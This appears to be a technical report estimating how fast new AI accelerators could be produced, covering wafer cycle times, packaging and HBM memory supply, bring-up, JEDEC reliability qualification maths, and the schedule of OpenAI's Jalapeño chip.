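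Few factories publish the raw process time, which excludes waiting, for a leading-edge process, so the best available approach is to estimate it from the number of steps. That number is in the hundreds according to the 2022 thesis and in the thousands according to Nvidia's account of TSMC's factories. The example below assumes 1,000 steps, of which 900 use machines that handle wafers one at a time and 100 use furnaces or chemical baths that treat a large batch together.

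If a lot of 25 wafers takes 30 minutes at each of the 900 single-wafer steps and three hours at each of the 100 batch steps, the total is 450 + 300 = 750 hours, or about 31 days. That is 0.39 days per layer, roughly a quarter of the ordinary cycle time. The total could be well above 31 days if there are more steps or they take longer, but it must be less than the time a priority lot takes.

Even this figure includes some waiting, because when a machine handles one wafer at a time, the other 24 wafers in the lot sit in the carrier. A wafer travelling alone might need only 10 minutes at each of the 900 steps, including loading and unloading, and the total would fall to 150 + 300 = 450 hours, or 19 days. The batch steps would then take up two-thirds of the time, because a furnace takes as long to treat one wafer as a hundred.

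| Case | Days per layer | Time for 80 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lot | 1.5 | 120 days |
| Priority lot | 0.75 | 60 days |
| Full lot that never waits for a machine | 0.39 | 31 days |
| Single wafer travelling alone, with the usual batch steps | 0.23 | 19 days |
| Single wafer travelling alone, with no batch steps | 0.10 | 8 days |

Published cycle times support only the figure for an ordinary lot. The other figures follow from the stated assumptions, and the last three are theoretical limits for an ordinary production line.

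### Processing every wafer on its own

The last row of the table assumes that single-wafer machines replace all the furnaces and baths, and each does its step in 20 minutes. Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022 with government backing, is building a factory on this principle for 2-nanometre chips. Press reports give its targets as about 50 days for an ordinary lot and about 15 for an urgent one, compared with about 120 days at a conventional foundry.

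These targets are at least physically possible. Over 80 layers, 50 days is 0.63 days per layer and 15 days is 0.19. The urgent target of 15 days is about twice the 8 days of pure processing in the example, which leaves about a week for transport, measurement and short waits. Volume would not be a serious obstacle either, because 120 wafers spaced 10 minutes apart would pass any point on the line in 20 hours.

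Rapidus gives up throughput to gain this speed. A furnace that treats 100 wafers in three hours finishes one every 1.8 minutes on average, while a machine that takes 20 minutes per wafer would need about 11 chambers to match it. More machines raise the cost per wafer, and some must stand idle part of the time to keep queues short. The company argues that data from individual wafers will let it correct its process sooner, which might recover some of the cost through better yields.

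Rapidus has made test transistors and plans to start volume production in 2027, so nobody can yet know how long its product wafers will take in a busy factory. Until then, a chip designed for its process falls outside the assumption that the process is already in production. If Rapidus meets its targets at scale, 50 days would become an ordinary cycle time for at least one foundry, less than half of today's figure.

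### Parking wafers before the metal layers

A foundry can also make the transistors on wafers in advance, then store the wafers until a customer supplies the wiring design. A high-performance AI processor has up to 19 metal layers, according to Wong and colleagues. If each needs one mask for its wires and another for the vertical connections beneath them, wiring accounts for 38 of the 80 mask layers. Finishing a stored wafer would then take 57 days at ordinary speed or about 29 days with priority.

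Parked wafers restrict the design because the wiring can only connect transistors that are already there. A new accelerator usually has its own arrangement of arithmetic units and memory blocks, so it needs its own transistor layers. To use parked wafers, its designers would have to accept a standard pattern of transistors chosen before anyone wrote the specification. Manufacturers have sold such chips for decades under names such as gate arrays and structured ASICs. They tend to be larger, slower and less efficient than fully custom chips, because some transistors go unused and others are in the wrong place. For an accelerator, that loss could cancel much of the benefit of the new design.

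Parked wafers are more useful as insurance. A firm can start extra wafers of its own new chip and hold some before the metal layers while engineers test the first samples. If they find a fault that new wiring can fix, the held wafers can go ahead with a few replacement masks. The firm must pay for wafers it may throw away, and the factory must keep them clean in storage. Parking lowers the expected delivery time, but it doesn't change the lower bound for a new design because the first trip through the factory takes just as long.

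### Changing only a few masks

Taalas, a Canadian start-up, has taken the idea of a standard base furthest. It builds the weights of one AI model (the numbers the model learned in training) directly into a chip's wiring, so the chip does not have to fetch them from separate memory. The company says it can turn a model it has never seen before into working hardware in about two months by changing only two masks.

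The claim is plausible even at normal factory speed. Making two masks might take two weeks. If the base wafers have already been processed up to the layers that change, and 20 mask layers remain, processing takes another 30 days at 1.5 days per layer. That leaves about two weeks for packaging and testing, and priority at the factory could save another 15 days.

Taalas's first chip, the HC1, contains Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. Meta released the model in July 2024, and Taalas presented the chip in February 2026. Most of that time probably went into developing the base design, which later models would share, so the HC1 does not test the claim. The better test will be how long Taalas takes to put a second and third model on the same base.

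The speed requires a less flexible chip. A conventional accelerator can load a new model in minutes, but a chip with fixed weights can run only the model built into it, apart from small adjustments. If a better model appears after a few months, the owner has to replace the hardware to use it. The base also limits how large a model can fit on each chip and which kinds of calculation it can perform.

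Taalas's two-month turnaround starts from a new set of weights rather than a new chip specification. If an AI system invented a better arithmetic unit or a better way to connect memory, Taalas would have to redesign the transistor layers of its base. It would then need a nearly complete new mask set and a full fabrication run, and the run takes about four months at ordinary speed or two with priority.

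## Process times for packaging, memory and production test

Turning finished wafers into tested accelerators takes about six weeks at ordinary speed, and a firm that paid for priority might do it in three. The memory in the package takes more than six months to make, longer than the accelerator's wafers take, but a firm can order standard memory before anyone has written the specification. The schedule therefore depends heavily on whether the new design can use existing parts.

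### From finished wafer to finished accelerator

The work begins with an electrical test of each die while the wafer is still whole. A tester touches the die's contacts through a probe card, a plate of fine needles, and records which dies work. Machines then thin the wafer by grinding its back and cut it into separate dies. Testing comes before assembly because one bad die could spoil a package that also contains a dozen costly memory stacks.

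TSMC calls its method for the next steps CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). Machines place the good logic dies and the memory stacks side by side on their shared base, a silicon interposer. Many interposers sit on one wafer, so the machines cut them apart and mount each assembly on a substrate, a small multilayer circuit board that spreads the tiny contacts to the wider spacing of a server board. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap*, TSMC is mass-producing assemblies 5.5 times the size of the largest possible die and claims yields above 98 per cent.

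The finished package goes through a final functional test and burn-in, in which testers run it at extreme temperatures and voltages, according to Grunewald and Phenicie. A system-level test may follow, running real software under conditions close to those in a server. These tests cover every unit, whereas the longer reliability tests use only samples.

### What the published times cover

Ning and colleagues provide a time for the whole stage. Their model is roughly

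stage time = fixed latency + testing time + assembly time

In the model, testing time grows with the number of dies and the transistors on each. Assembly time grows with the number of packages, the dies in each package and the area of those dies. The model also includes a fixed latency of six weeks, based on published industry figures, though its values do not describe any particular company. It uses the same six weeks for every process from 250 to 5 nanometres, so the figure leaves out the extra steps in CoWoS. For a large accelerator, six weeks is more likely to be too short than too long.

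TSMC has given longer times, but they cover more than packaging one lot. TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, reported that a TSMC packaging executive said demand for AI chips had cut the time from final design to mass production and packaging from seven quarters to three. A Taipei Times article quoting TSMC's Jun He, reposted on SemiWiki, gives three quarters as the time to raise output from zero to its peak, 30 per cent less than before. A cut from seven quarters to three would be 57 per cent, so the two reports cannot both describe the same interval. The first interval includes the wafer run, and the second includes months of rising output.

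Test times are rising quickly. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* relays a claim that Nvidia's Blackwell takes three to four times as long to test as the previous generation, Hopper, and that its successor, Rubin, could take up to seven times as long. Longer tests mainly increase the number of testers a firm needs, and they add little calendar time if it has enough of them. If a Hopper package needed 10 minutes on a tester and a Rubin package needed 70, each Rubin would still spend little more than an hour there. Testing 10,000 of them would take about 11,700 tester-hours, enough to keep 17 testers busy for a month.

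### Parts that depend on the new design

The interposer's wiring must line up with the new die's contacts, and the substrate must fit the interposer. Probe cards and test sockets also depend on where the contacts are, and the test program depends on the die's logic. If design takes no time, suppliers can start work on all of these at tape-out, while the foundry makes the masks and processes the wafers. As with the masks for the upper layers, a part causes a delay only if it arrives after the line needs it.

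Ordinary wafers are ready on day 134 after tape-out, allowing two weeks for the first mask and 120 days for processing. Priority wafers are ready on day 67. Interposers should easily be ready in time at either speed because they consist mostly of wiring and need far fewer layers than a processor. An interposer with ten mask layers would take 15 days to process at 1.5 days per layer, plus time to make the masks and the vertical connections through the silicon.

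Substrates and test hardware are more likely to cause delays on a fast schedule. The line needs substrates around day 160 at ordinary speed, but around day 80 with priority. A hypothetical substrate with a lead time of 100 days would arrive about 60 days early at ordinary speed and about 20 days late with priority. Probe cards have even less slack because the first die test needs them as soon as the wafers are finished. A firm that pays to speed up its wafers therefore needs to check that its other suppliers can deliver in time.

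Designers could avoid some of this risk by keeping the contact layout of an earlier chip, so that the new die fits an existing interposer and substrate. They would then have to accept the old limits on die size, power delivery and the number of memory stacks.

### When memory sets the schedule

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of thinned memory dies joined by vertical connections through the silicon. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* describes stacks of eight or twelve memory dies on a base die, a logic chip that links the stack to the processor. TrendForce (2024) put HBM's full production cycle, from wafer start to final packaging, at more than two quarters. That is 1.5 to 2 months longer than for DDR5, the ordinary memory used in servers.

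The packaging line needs memory around day 145 after tape-out if the wafers run at ordinary speed, or day 75 if they get priority. Memory ordered at tape-out would take two quarters to produce, so it would arrive on day 182 at the earliest. The logic dies would wait for it for five weeks or more at ordinary speed and at least 15 weeks with priority, so most of the money spent on faster wafers would be wasted.

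A firm can remove the whole delay by ordering standard memory stacks several months before it freezes the specification. It has to predict only the type of memory and roughly how much it will need, and it could put any surplus into another product. The main drawback is the commitment. TrendForce found in 2024 that customers could not freely cancel most of that year's orders.

A design that needs a new type of memory puts memory back on the longest path. TweakTown's *SK hynix supplies 'early' HBM4 samples* reports that HBM3E, the generation used in Blackwell, took seven months to go from the Korean manufacturer SK hynix's first samples to mass production. HBM4 took 15 months, about twice as long. SK hynix shipped the first 12-layer samples in March 2025, according to TrendForce (2025), and began mass-production shipments to Nvidia at the end of June 2026, according to *SK Hynix reportedly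 starts Nvidia HBM4 shipments ahead of September ramp* (Sherri Wang, 2026). SK hynix's American rival Micron began shipping HBM4 for Nvidia's Rubin platform in March 2026 (S&P Global, 2026).

Design changes caused part of the HBM4 delay. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Fuels HBM4 Race* (2026) says Nvidia raised its speed requirement above 11 gigabits per second per connection, which forced SK hynix, Samsung and Micron to revise their designs and submit new samples. Instant design could eliminate this redesign work, but each revision would still need new silicon.

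Customers also have to check that new memory works with their processors. I-Connect007's *Manufacturers Anticipate Completion of NVIDIA's HBM3e Verification by 1Q24* cites a TrendForce estimate that this takes two quarters. One production cycle for samples, two quarters of verification and a second production cycle for the product would take at least 18 months. If the memory worked the first time and its maker had started production at risk, one cycle of just over six months would be enough, which is still about two months longer than an ordinary logic wafer takes.

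Custom base dies fall between standard memory and a new memory type. Digital Today reports that from HBM4 onwards, memory makers are moving to base dies tailored to each customer. They cannot sell one customer's stacks to another, so they have little reason to hold stock. If a new accelerator needs its own base die, the memory maker could prepare the memory dies in advance but could not stack them until the base die came back from a foundry. HBM takes 1.5 to 2 months longer to produce than DDR5. If stacking and testing account for most of that difference, and the base die is ready at the same time as the accelerator's logic, the accelerator would wait about six to eight weeks for its memory, roughly doubling the time for this stage. Reusing a base die from an earlier product would avoid the wait.

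### Supply in late 2026

Shortages of packaging and memory can delay a chip by much more time than the work itself takes. The bounds exclude this wait by assuming that the firm has reserved capacity. In late 2026, few firms could obtain that capacity at short notice.

TSMC was considering raising CoWoS prices by 10 to 20 per cent, according to Taiwanese press reports that it had not confirmed. Tom's Hardware puts its CoWoS capacity at just over 106,000 wafers a month in 2026, with a target of 227,000 in 2027, while Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?* gives more than 130,000 and 200,000. About ten of the largest current assemblies fit on one interposer wafer, so 10,000 accelerators would need roughly 1,000 wafers, less than 1 per cent of a month's capacity on either estimate. But other customers have already claimed that capacity. Futurum's *Jalapeño in Nine Months*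 argues that packaging supply could limit the deployment of OpenAI's first accelerator more than design did, because Google's and Meta's chips need the same packaging lines.

Adding capacity is slow. Chipmaking tools that used to arrive within three to six months now take up to eight, Tom's Hardware reports. GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, has agreed to make interposers for TSMC but doesn't expect to raise output until the first half of 2028. TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* reports that some customers have turned to other packaging firms, such as Amkor and ASE, and that wafers from TSMC's Arizona factory still have to be flown to Taiwan for packaging. At the end of October, Futurum described a substrate shortage at Intel that had shifted the bottleneck for server processors to packaging.

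Memory is even harder to obtain. SK hynix told investors on 28 October that its memory output was "effectively sold out" through 2029, counting sales still under negotiation (Korea JoongAng Daily, *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029*). SK hynix (2026) says signed long-term agreements cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, and it expects demand to exceed supply through 2030. It had also finished negotiating HBM volumes and prices for 2027 (Kwon and Park, 2026, *SK hynix: DRAM and HBM sold out until 2029*). Micron had allocated its entire 2026 supply by the end of 2025.

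*Demand Is Twice Supply* (Dong, 2026) reports that, according to SK hynix, customers wanted more than twice as much HBM as it could supply. SK hynix said some customers are choosing stacks of eight memory dies over twelve because the same quantity of memory then makes more stacks, and so more accelerators. A company with no existing supply agreements might therefore wait years for memory, however quickly it could design a chip. A large chip firm could divert stacks from its older products to a new one if both use the same type.

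### Low and central estimates

The central estimate for packaging and production test is six weeks, a figure from Ning and colleagues. The low estimate of three weeks assumes priority on every machine, enough testers and a packaging plant close to the wafer factory. The table also includes an estimate with no waiting, to show the physical bound. Every number in the table except the six-week total is an assumption.

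| Step | No waiting | Low estimate, with priority | Central estimate, ordinary speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical test of each die | 1 day | 2 days | 5 days |
| Thinning and dicing | 2 days | 4 days | 8 days |
| Attaching logic and memory to the interposer | 3 days | 6 days | 13 days |
| Mounting on the substrate | 1 day | 3 days | 7 days |
| Final test, burn-in and system-level test | 2 days | 4 days | 7 days |
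| Transport between sites | None | 2 days | 2 days |
| Total | 9 days | 21 days | 42 days |

All three totals assume standard memory is already in stock and the substrates and test hardware arrive on time. With mask and wafer times added, the first packaged accelerators would be ready about 176 days after tape-out at ordinary speed and about 88 days with priority.

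## Bring-up and reliability tests on the first chips

Once the first packaged accelerators arrive, the standard stress tests take six to seven weeks. Bring-up could take as little as eight days if an AI system made every engineering decision instantly. A firm can do most of this work while its production wafers are still in the factory, so the tests often add nothing to the schedule, though they affect it most when the firm has rushed every other step.

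### The order of work in bring-up

Engineers test the power supplies first. They mount a sample on a test board, slowly raise each supply voltage with a limit on the current, and watch for short circuits. BNN Bloomberg's *Ticker Take* (2026) describes small voltage probes on a chip at Amazon's design laboratory in Austin, where engineers check that current flows as designed. A supply that sags under load can cause errors that look like mistakes in the logic, so it makes sense to rule out power problems before checking the logic.

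Next the engineers start the clocks and read a known identification number from the chip. Then they turn to the high-bandwidth memory, whose links are so fast that the chip must adjust the timing of each connection. They look for settings that work on every sample. They also run test patterns like those in production test, this time to find faults in the design.

If the patterns pass, the engineers load the firmware that starts the chip and manages its power, then drivers and small programs. Next they run real AI workloads and compare the results with those from the emulator. Finally, they repeat the tests at many voltages, temperatures and clock speeds to find where the chip stops working. The results determine the speed and power limits the firm can promise.

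The first steps can go quickly. In AIChief's *Inside Amazon's Trainium lab*, Kris King, the director of the Austin laboratory, likens the first power-on to an overnight party. Microsoft says in *Maia 200* that AI models ran on its accelerator of that name within days of the first packaged part arriving. But running a model only starts the workload tests, and most of the hardware time comes after that.

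### Which bring-up tasks a superhuman engineer could compress

Much of bring-up is working out why something failed and deciding what to try next. A superhuman engineer could do that almost instantly, but would still have to wait for each test to run. The table gives estimates of how long the tests would still take if the firm had 50 packaged samples, each with its own test rig. All the times are assumptions.

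| Step | Work an AI system could do almost instantly | Time left on hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Power, clocks and reset | Interpreting measurements, tracing short circuits | 0.5 days |
| Memory links | Choosing signal settings | 1 day |
| Test patterns | Diagnosing failures | 0.5 days |
| Firmware and drivers | Writing and correcting code | 1 day |
| Real workloads | Explaining wrong results, devising workarounds | 3 days |
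| Voltage and temperature sweeps | Planning the sweep, interpreting the results | 2 days |
| Total | | 8 days |

The workload tests take three days because some faults are rare, and the team can't find a fault nobody suspects by reasoning alone; it has to run the chips until the fault appears. If a fault appears on average once in 1,000 hours of operation, the team needs about 3,000 hours in total to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. That takes 2.5 days with 50 samples, but 12.5 days with ten.

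More samples do less to shorten the sweeps. Five voltages, five temperatures and three clock speeds make 75 combinations, which take 37.5 hours at 30 minutes each, plus time for heating and cooling. Each sample should go through all 75, rather than a share of them, because chips differ slightly from one another.

Eight days is also only enough if everything works after one round. If the workloads expose two faults that new firmware can work around, repeating the last two steps after each fix brings the total to 18 days. A fault that firmware cannot work around requires a new stepping, which the lower bound excludes.

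In his scenarios for 2027 to 2031, Wang assumes much smaller gains, with functional testing and qualification together becoming 1.05 to 1.5 times faster. These figures are illustrative and apply to ordinary projects with better tools, not to a laboratory run by an AI system.

Meta's *The Need for Speed* (2025) gives some idea of how much time better organisation can save. Meta put servers with Nvidia's A100 chip into production 20 months after the chip became generally available. It cut this to four months for the next generation, the H100, and to one month for its own Artemis accelerator. Its engineers removed the padding from time estimates, mapped the dependencies between tasks and worked on software and hardware in parallel. They had new engineering samples running real workloads within hours. But Meta counts from when a chip is ready for general release, so the figures mostly measure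 how long it took to fit finished chips into its data centres.

### The standard stress tests

Chipmakers usually plan qualification around JESD47, a standard from the industry body JEDEC. The table gives the main stresses from the 2018 version, *Stress-Test-Driven Qualification of Integrated Circuits*. JEDEC revised the standard in December 2022 and again in August 2025.

| Stress | Conditions | Parts | Duration |
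|---|---|---|---|
| High-temperature operating life | Chip powered at 125 °C or above, maximum operating voltage | 3 lots of 77 | 1,000 hours (42 days) |
| Early-life failure rate | Same | Depends on the target | 48 to 168 hours (2 to 7 days) |
| Low-temperature operating life | Chip powered at low temperature | 1 lot of 32 | 1,000 hours (42 days) |
| High-temperature storage | 150 °C, no power | 3 lots of 25 | 1,000 hours (42 days) |
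| Humidity, standard test | 85 °C, 85 per cent humidity, voltage applied | 3 lots of 25 | 1,000 hours (42 days) |
| Humidity, faster alternative | 110 °C, 85 per cent humidity, voltage applied | 3 lots of 25 | 264 hours (11 days) |
| Temperature cycling | 0 to 125 °C, or 0 to 100 °C | 3 lots of 25 | 1,500 or 2,300 cycles |
| Static discharge and latch-up (a self-sustaining short circuit) | Brief electrical pulses | 3 per test | No fixed duration |

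No part may fail in any of the long tests. The best-known test is high-temperature operating life (HTOL), in which 231 chips run in an oven for 1,000 hours. That duration is still in use, and *Semiconductor devices* (2025), a test method from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), calls it a "common legacy stress duration".

A laboratory can run the tests side by side on different samples, so the longest test determines the total time. A thousand hours is 41.7 days, but under the IEC method, time spent heating or cooling the oven or measuring the parts does not count. Three pauses of two days each would extend the test to about 48 days.

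Temperature cycling can take just as long. JEDEC lists other temperature ranges but cautions that those reaching well below freezing may not suit packages with the die face down on an organic substrate, the usual design for large accelerators. That leaves the two ranges in the table, which take 31 and 48 days at an assumed rate of two cycles an hour.

The samples must come from the production site and go through the full production process, including burn-in, so engineering samples that skipped a step do not count. JEDEC also normally requires samples from at least three non-consecutive lots, to capture variation between them. A firm that sent only one lot through the factory would have to wait for two more.

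### From hours in an oven to years of use

HTOL relies on heat to speed up ageing. Engineers usually estimate by how much with the Arrhenius equation, which describes how the rate of a chemical reaction depends on temperature:

acceleration factor = exp[(activation energy ÷ k) × (1 ÷ temperature in use − 1 ÷ temperature in the test)]

The activation energy, in electronvolts (eV), measures how strongly a particular failure process responds to heat. Boltzmann's constant, k, is 0.00008617 eV per kelvin. Both temperatures are the silicon's own, in kelvins.

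This example uses an activation energy of 0.7 eV, a test at 125 °C (398 K) and a chip that runs at 55 °C (328 K) in use. Dividing 0.7 by Boltzmann's constant, k, gives 8,123, and the reciprocals of the two temperatures in kelvin differ by 0.000536. The product of these numbers is 4.35, and exp(4.35) is about 78. Each hour in the oven therefore represents about 78 hours of use, so 1,000 hours represent almost nine years.

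An accelerator under constant load might run at 85 °C instead. The difference between the reciprocals then falls to 0.00028 and the acceleration factor to about 10, so the same test represents only 13 months.

| Temperature in use | Use represented at 0.7 eV | Use represented at 0.4 eV |
|---|---|---|
| 55 °C | 8.9 years (factor 78) | 1.4 years (factor 12) |
| 85 °C | 13 months (factor 9.8) | 5 months (factor 3.7) |

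Even with an activation energy of 0.7 eV, a test representing five years of continuous use at 85 °C would have to last about 4,500 hours, or six months. Unlike many other products, accelerators run almost continuously. *Automotive Electronics Reliability Testing Starts and Ends with the Mission Profile*, by the chipmaker Monolithic Power Systems, gives the example of a part that operates for 12,000 hours at an average of 87 °C, a total that an accelerator running nonstop would reach in 500 days.

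The 42-day (1,000-hour) test length is a convention, not a physical minimum, and passing the test does not guarantee a long life. JEDEC acknowledges that 1,000 hours may be too short for some products and recommends adding wear data from tests on wafers. IEC's method sets the duration according to the lifetime the product needs and how much the test speeds up aging. An accelerator chip that runs hot and is expected to last five years could therefore need a longer test.

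### What zero failures can prove

If a fraction p of all chips would fail the test, the chance that n randomly chosen chips all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that the result leaves plausible at 90 per cent confidence, set this chance to 10 per cent:

(1 − p)²³¹ = 0.10, so p = 1 − 0.10^(1/231) ≈ 0.0099

If none of 231 parts fails, a firm can be 90 per cent confident that no more than about 1 per cent of chips would fail the same stress. In a first month's production of 10,000 accelerators, that could mean up to about 100 bad chips. A design in which 0.3 per cent of chips would fail has an even chance of passing the test. To show a rate below 0.1 per cent with the same confidence, the firm would need to test about 2,300 parts without a failure.

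JEDEC permits smaller samples in some cases, such as a single expensive component, for which a firm may test a third as many parts. If 77 parts are tested and none fail, the upper limit on the failure rate at 90 per cent confidence rises to 2.9 per cent.

Testing more chips for fewer hours can replace a longer test only if chips fail at a constant rate. In that case, testing 2,310 parts for 100 hours, which takes just over four days, is equivalent to testing 231 parts for 1,000 hours, because both give 231,000 hours of operation in total. Texas Instruments' *The HTOL-Based Approach* (2024) notes that the constant-rate assumption no longer holds when parts begin to wear out at the end of their useful life. If a wire on every chip gradually thinned and broke after 600 hours in the oven, the 100-hour test would miss the defect, even though it would make every part fail the 1,000-hour test.

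A superhuman engineer could learn more from those 100 hours. Circuits often slow down a little before they fail, and the resistance of a thinning wire rises, so careful measurements might reveal the problem early. But to predict from a small change when the chip will fail, the engineer needs a reliable model of how that kind of wear progresses. Passing the test doesn't provide that model, because zero failures are compatible with an activation energy of either 0.7 eV, which implies almost nine years of life at 55 °C, or 0.4 eV, which implies as little as 1.4 years.

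The German industry association ZVEI makes a similar point about chips for cars in *Robustness Validation Semiconductor* (2015). It says engineers need thorough knowledge of the failure mechanisms, the conditions of use and the product's design to compress years into a short test. An AI system could reason about all three much better than people do, but where the knowledge is missing, somebody still has to stress parts until they change.

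### Hotter tests and higher voltages

For chips on an existing process, much of that knowledge is already available, and firms use it to shorten tests. Texas Instruments' *PCN20251015000.2A Notification* (2025), a notice to customers about a product change, lists four HTOL options that the company treats as equivalent at 0.7 eV:

| Oven test | Duration |
|---|---|
| 125 °C | 1,000 hours (42 days) |
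| 140 °C | 480 hours (20 days) |
| 150 °C | 300 hours (12.5 days) |
| 155 °C | 240 hours (10 days) |

The shortest option, 240 hours at 155 °C, saves a month, but only if the activation energy of 0.7 eV is right. For a failure process with an activation energy of 0.4 eV, those 240 hours are equivalent to only about 540 hours at 125 °C.

Higher voltage also speeds up some kinds of wear. Microchip's *Definition of Terms* estimates that lifetime changes by a factor of 2.72 for every 0.1 volts. If the same factor applied to an accelerator and multiplied the effect of heat, an extra 0.1 volts would cut 240 hours to 88, less than four days. Firms can raise the voltage only so far, because IEC's method forbids a test voltage above the chip's absolute maximum rating. Memory stacks may also tolerate less heat than the logic die beside them. If so, a laboratory would have to cool the memory separately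 or find another way to test the logic.

Too much stress can also produce misleading results. JEDEC warns that very hot storage can create voids in metal joints that would never form in normal use, so a part might fail for an irrelevant reason. Storage above 180 °C can suppress another kind of damage that would occur at lower temperatures, so a part might pass when it should have failed.

A faster test can become standard once engineers understand the failure process well enough, as happened with humidity testing. JEDEC's *Highly Accelerated Temperature and Humidity Stress Test (HAST)* treats 96 hours at 130 °C as equivalent to at least 1,000 hours at 85 °C, if moisture spreads fully through the part within 24 hours. This replaced a six-week test with a four-day one. For the type of package used in accelerators, JEDEC suggests a gentler version at 110 °C, which takes 11 days.

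### Evidence from earlier chips and from wear models

A firm can also reuse evidence from chips it has already tested. JEDEC groups products into a qualification family if they share a manufacturing process and design rules and have similar circuits. A new chip in a qualified family needs samples from one lot instead of three, and data from earlier products can replace some of the tests. Texas Instruments' *Qualification by Similarity (Qualification Family)* (2025) says that this lets a product go into production sooner.

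A firm's second accelerator on the same process would benefit more than its first, but JEDEC still requires new tests for changes such as a major new circuit block or a new combination of chip and package. Every new chip also needs its own tests for static discharge, latch-up and basic electrical behaviour, but these are short and would rarely delay the schedule. If bring-up leads to a new stepping with only minor logic changes, JEDEC says functional checks may be enough.

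Wear models offer a more radical shortcut. Texas Instruments' *Comparison of Design-Based Approach vs. HTOL Approach* (2024) argues that HTOL is a poor test of two important kinds of wear: electromigration, in which current gradually moves metal atoms along a wire, and damage to transistors from fast-moving electrons. Both depend on how fast the chip switches, and HTOL usually runs chips well below full speed. Texas Instruments instead estimates lifetime from the foundry's wear models and the details of the design, which it considers more accurate.

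An AI system could make those calculations before tape-out. Building the models takes time because parts have to be stressed, but for an existing process the foundry has already done this. JEDEC does not require a firm to repeat those wear tests for every new chip. The models are likely to miss manufacturing defects and unexpected interactions between the die, the memory and the package. Texas Instruments says HTOL can reveal defects that make a chip's thin insulating layers break down early.

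Conditions of use matter as much as the model. For a server, JEDEC assumes just 44 temperature swings of 40 °C over 11 years. Damage to solder joints grows roughly with the square of the temperature swing, so 2,300 cycles of 100 °C represent

2,300 × (100 ÷ 40)² = 14,375 swings of 40 °C

This is more than 300 times what JEDEC's server needs, so a far shorter test would seem to be enough for that server. But an accelerator that warms and cools by 40 °C ten times a day would go through 18,250 swings in five years, which even the full test would not cover. A firm would need to know its chip's future workloads before it could safely shorten the test.

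### Shipping before the tests finish

An operator that builds accelerators for its own data centres can install the chips while the stress tests continue and accept that some may fail. JEDEC recommends that suppliers and customers agree on a sampling plan, and here both are part of the same company.

Deploying 10,000 accelerators six weeks early gains 60,000 accelerator-weeks of computing. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a hidden flaw that the tests would have caught and that makes 30 per cent of the chips fail in their first year. The expected loss is 300 chips. If those chips fail after six months on average instead of lasting four years, the expected loss of computing is about 55,000 accelerator-weeks.

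The two sides are nearly equal on these invented numbers, but the comparison undervalues early deployment. Computing now is usually worth more to an AI company than computing in three years, when newer chips are available. Waiting also would not have produced 10,000 sound chips six weeks later, because a flaw found in testing could take months to fix.

However, one failed chip can stop a job that uses thousands. If the flaw existed, 3,000 failures in a year would interrupt a job running on the whole fleet about every three hours. Meta had similar trouble with its A100 servers, where training jobs often failed or stalled for reasons that were hard to diagnose. Chips that keep running but give wrong answers could be worse.

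Stress tests remain useful after deployment because the test samples age faster than the deployed chips. With an acceleration factor of 9.8, a flaw that appears after a year of normal use would show up in the oven after about 37 days. If testing and deployment began on the same day, the operator would have almost 11 months to respond. It could order replacements or run the chips at a lower voltage, though the lower voltage that extends their life might also slow them down. This early warning would cover only the kinds of wear that the test accelerates.

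Even an operator in a hurry would probably want the early-life test, since a fault that makes many chips fail within weeks would cancel the benefit of getting them sooner. The test takes two to seven days and could run alongside bring-up.

| Work | When a firm needs the result | What it can overlap |
|---|---|---|
| First power-on and main functions | Before it commits production wafers, unless it starts them at risk | Only wafers started at risk |
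| Long workloads and sweeps | Before it fixes the final voltage and clock speed | Production wafer processing |
| Static discharge, latch-up and early-life tests | Before the first units ship | Bring-up and production wafer processing |
| Operating life, storage, humidity and temperature cycling | Before sale to outside customers | Production wafers, packaging and, for an operator that accepts the risk, early use |
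| Burn-in and final test of each unit | Before that unit ships | Nothing for that unit |

Production wafers started after bring-up take about 162 days to process and package at ordinary speed, or 81 days with priority. A 48-day qualification that starts at the same time finishes well before the wafers do, so it adds nothing to the schedule. Qualification can cause a delay if the firm started its production wafers at risk, before finishing bring-up, because finished accelerators may then be ready before the test results. If the samples later pass, the operator has lost nothing by using those accelerators early, because they were production-grade when they left the line.

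## What records of recent accelerators and surveys of first silicon show

Recent AI accelerators have taken between about seven months and well over a year to go from tape-out to volume production. Revisions account for part of that time in many chip projects. In the latest industry survey, only 5 per cent of engineers working on conventional chips reported success with first silicon.

### OpenAI's Jalapeño

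Jalapeño, an accelerator that OpenAI designed with the chip company Broadcom, is the best-known fast chip project that used AI. It is built for inference, which means running trained models. OpenAI (2026) announced in June that the chip had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months, and said it believed this was the fastest development cycle for any advanced high-performance chip of its kind.

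OpenAI described the nine-month period both as "initial design to manufacturing tape-out" and as "from design to production". It had only engineering samples at the time, so "production" can mean little more than the handover to the factory.

*OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) gives a longer figure of about 16 months, from mid-2024, when OpenAI began hiring the team, to tape-out in November 2025. OpenAI's nine-month figure would put the start in February 2025. A new team would have needed some of the seven months in between to recruit engineers and choose an architecture. But Shan and colleagues also write that design work began in mid-2024, so OpenAI's figure probably leaves out some early design. Nine months is probably the closer figure for a schedule that starts with a frozen specification.

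The November date refers to the package tape-out. By 25 August 2026, OpenAI's engineers had spent three months on bring-up, so first silicon must have arrived around late May, about 190 days after tape-out. Because the published dates are rounded to the month, the gap could be 160 to 220 days. Masks, wafers and packaging typically take a total of 176 days at ordinary speed, which falls within this range. With priority at every stage, the samples might have arrived in three months. OpenAI therefore either paid for little priority or had to wait for something else, such as its new HBM4 memory.

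Bring-up went quickly. The samples were running AI models at the intended clock speed and power in June, about a month after they arrived. By August they could run several large open models, including DeepSeek R1, and scored as well as Nvidia's chips on a mathematics test. OpenAI supplied the performance figures, though Shan and colleagues watched some of the runs in its laboratory.

A second stepping, B0, was already in the factory in August. Shan and colleagues describe its changes as optimisations that improve performance per watt by about 25 per cent. B0 also gives engineers better records of what happens inside the chip while a program runs.

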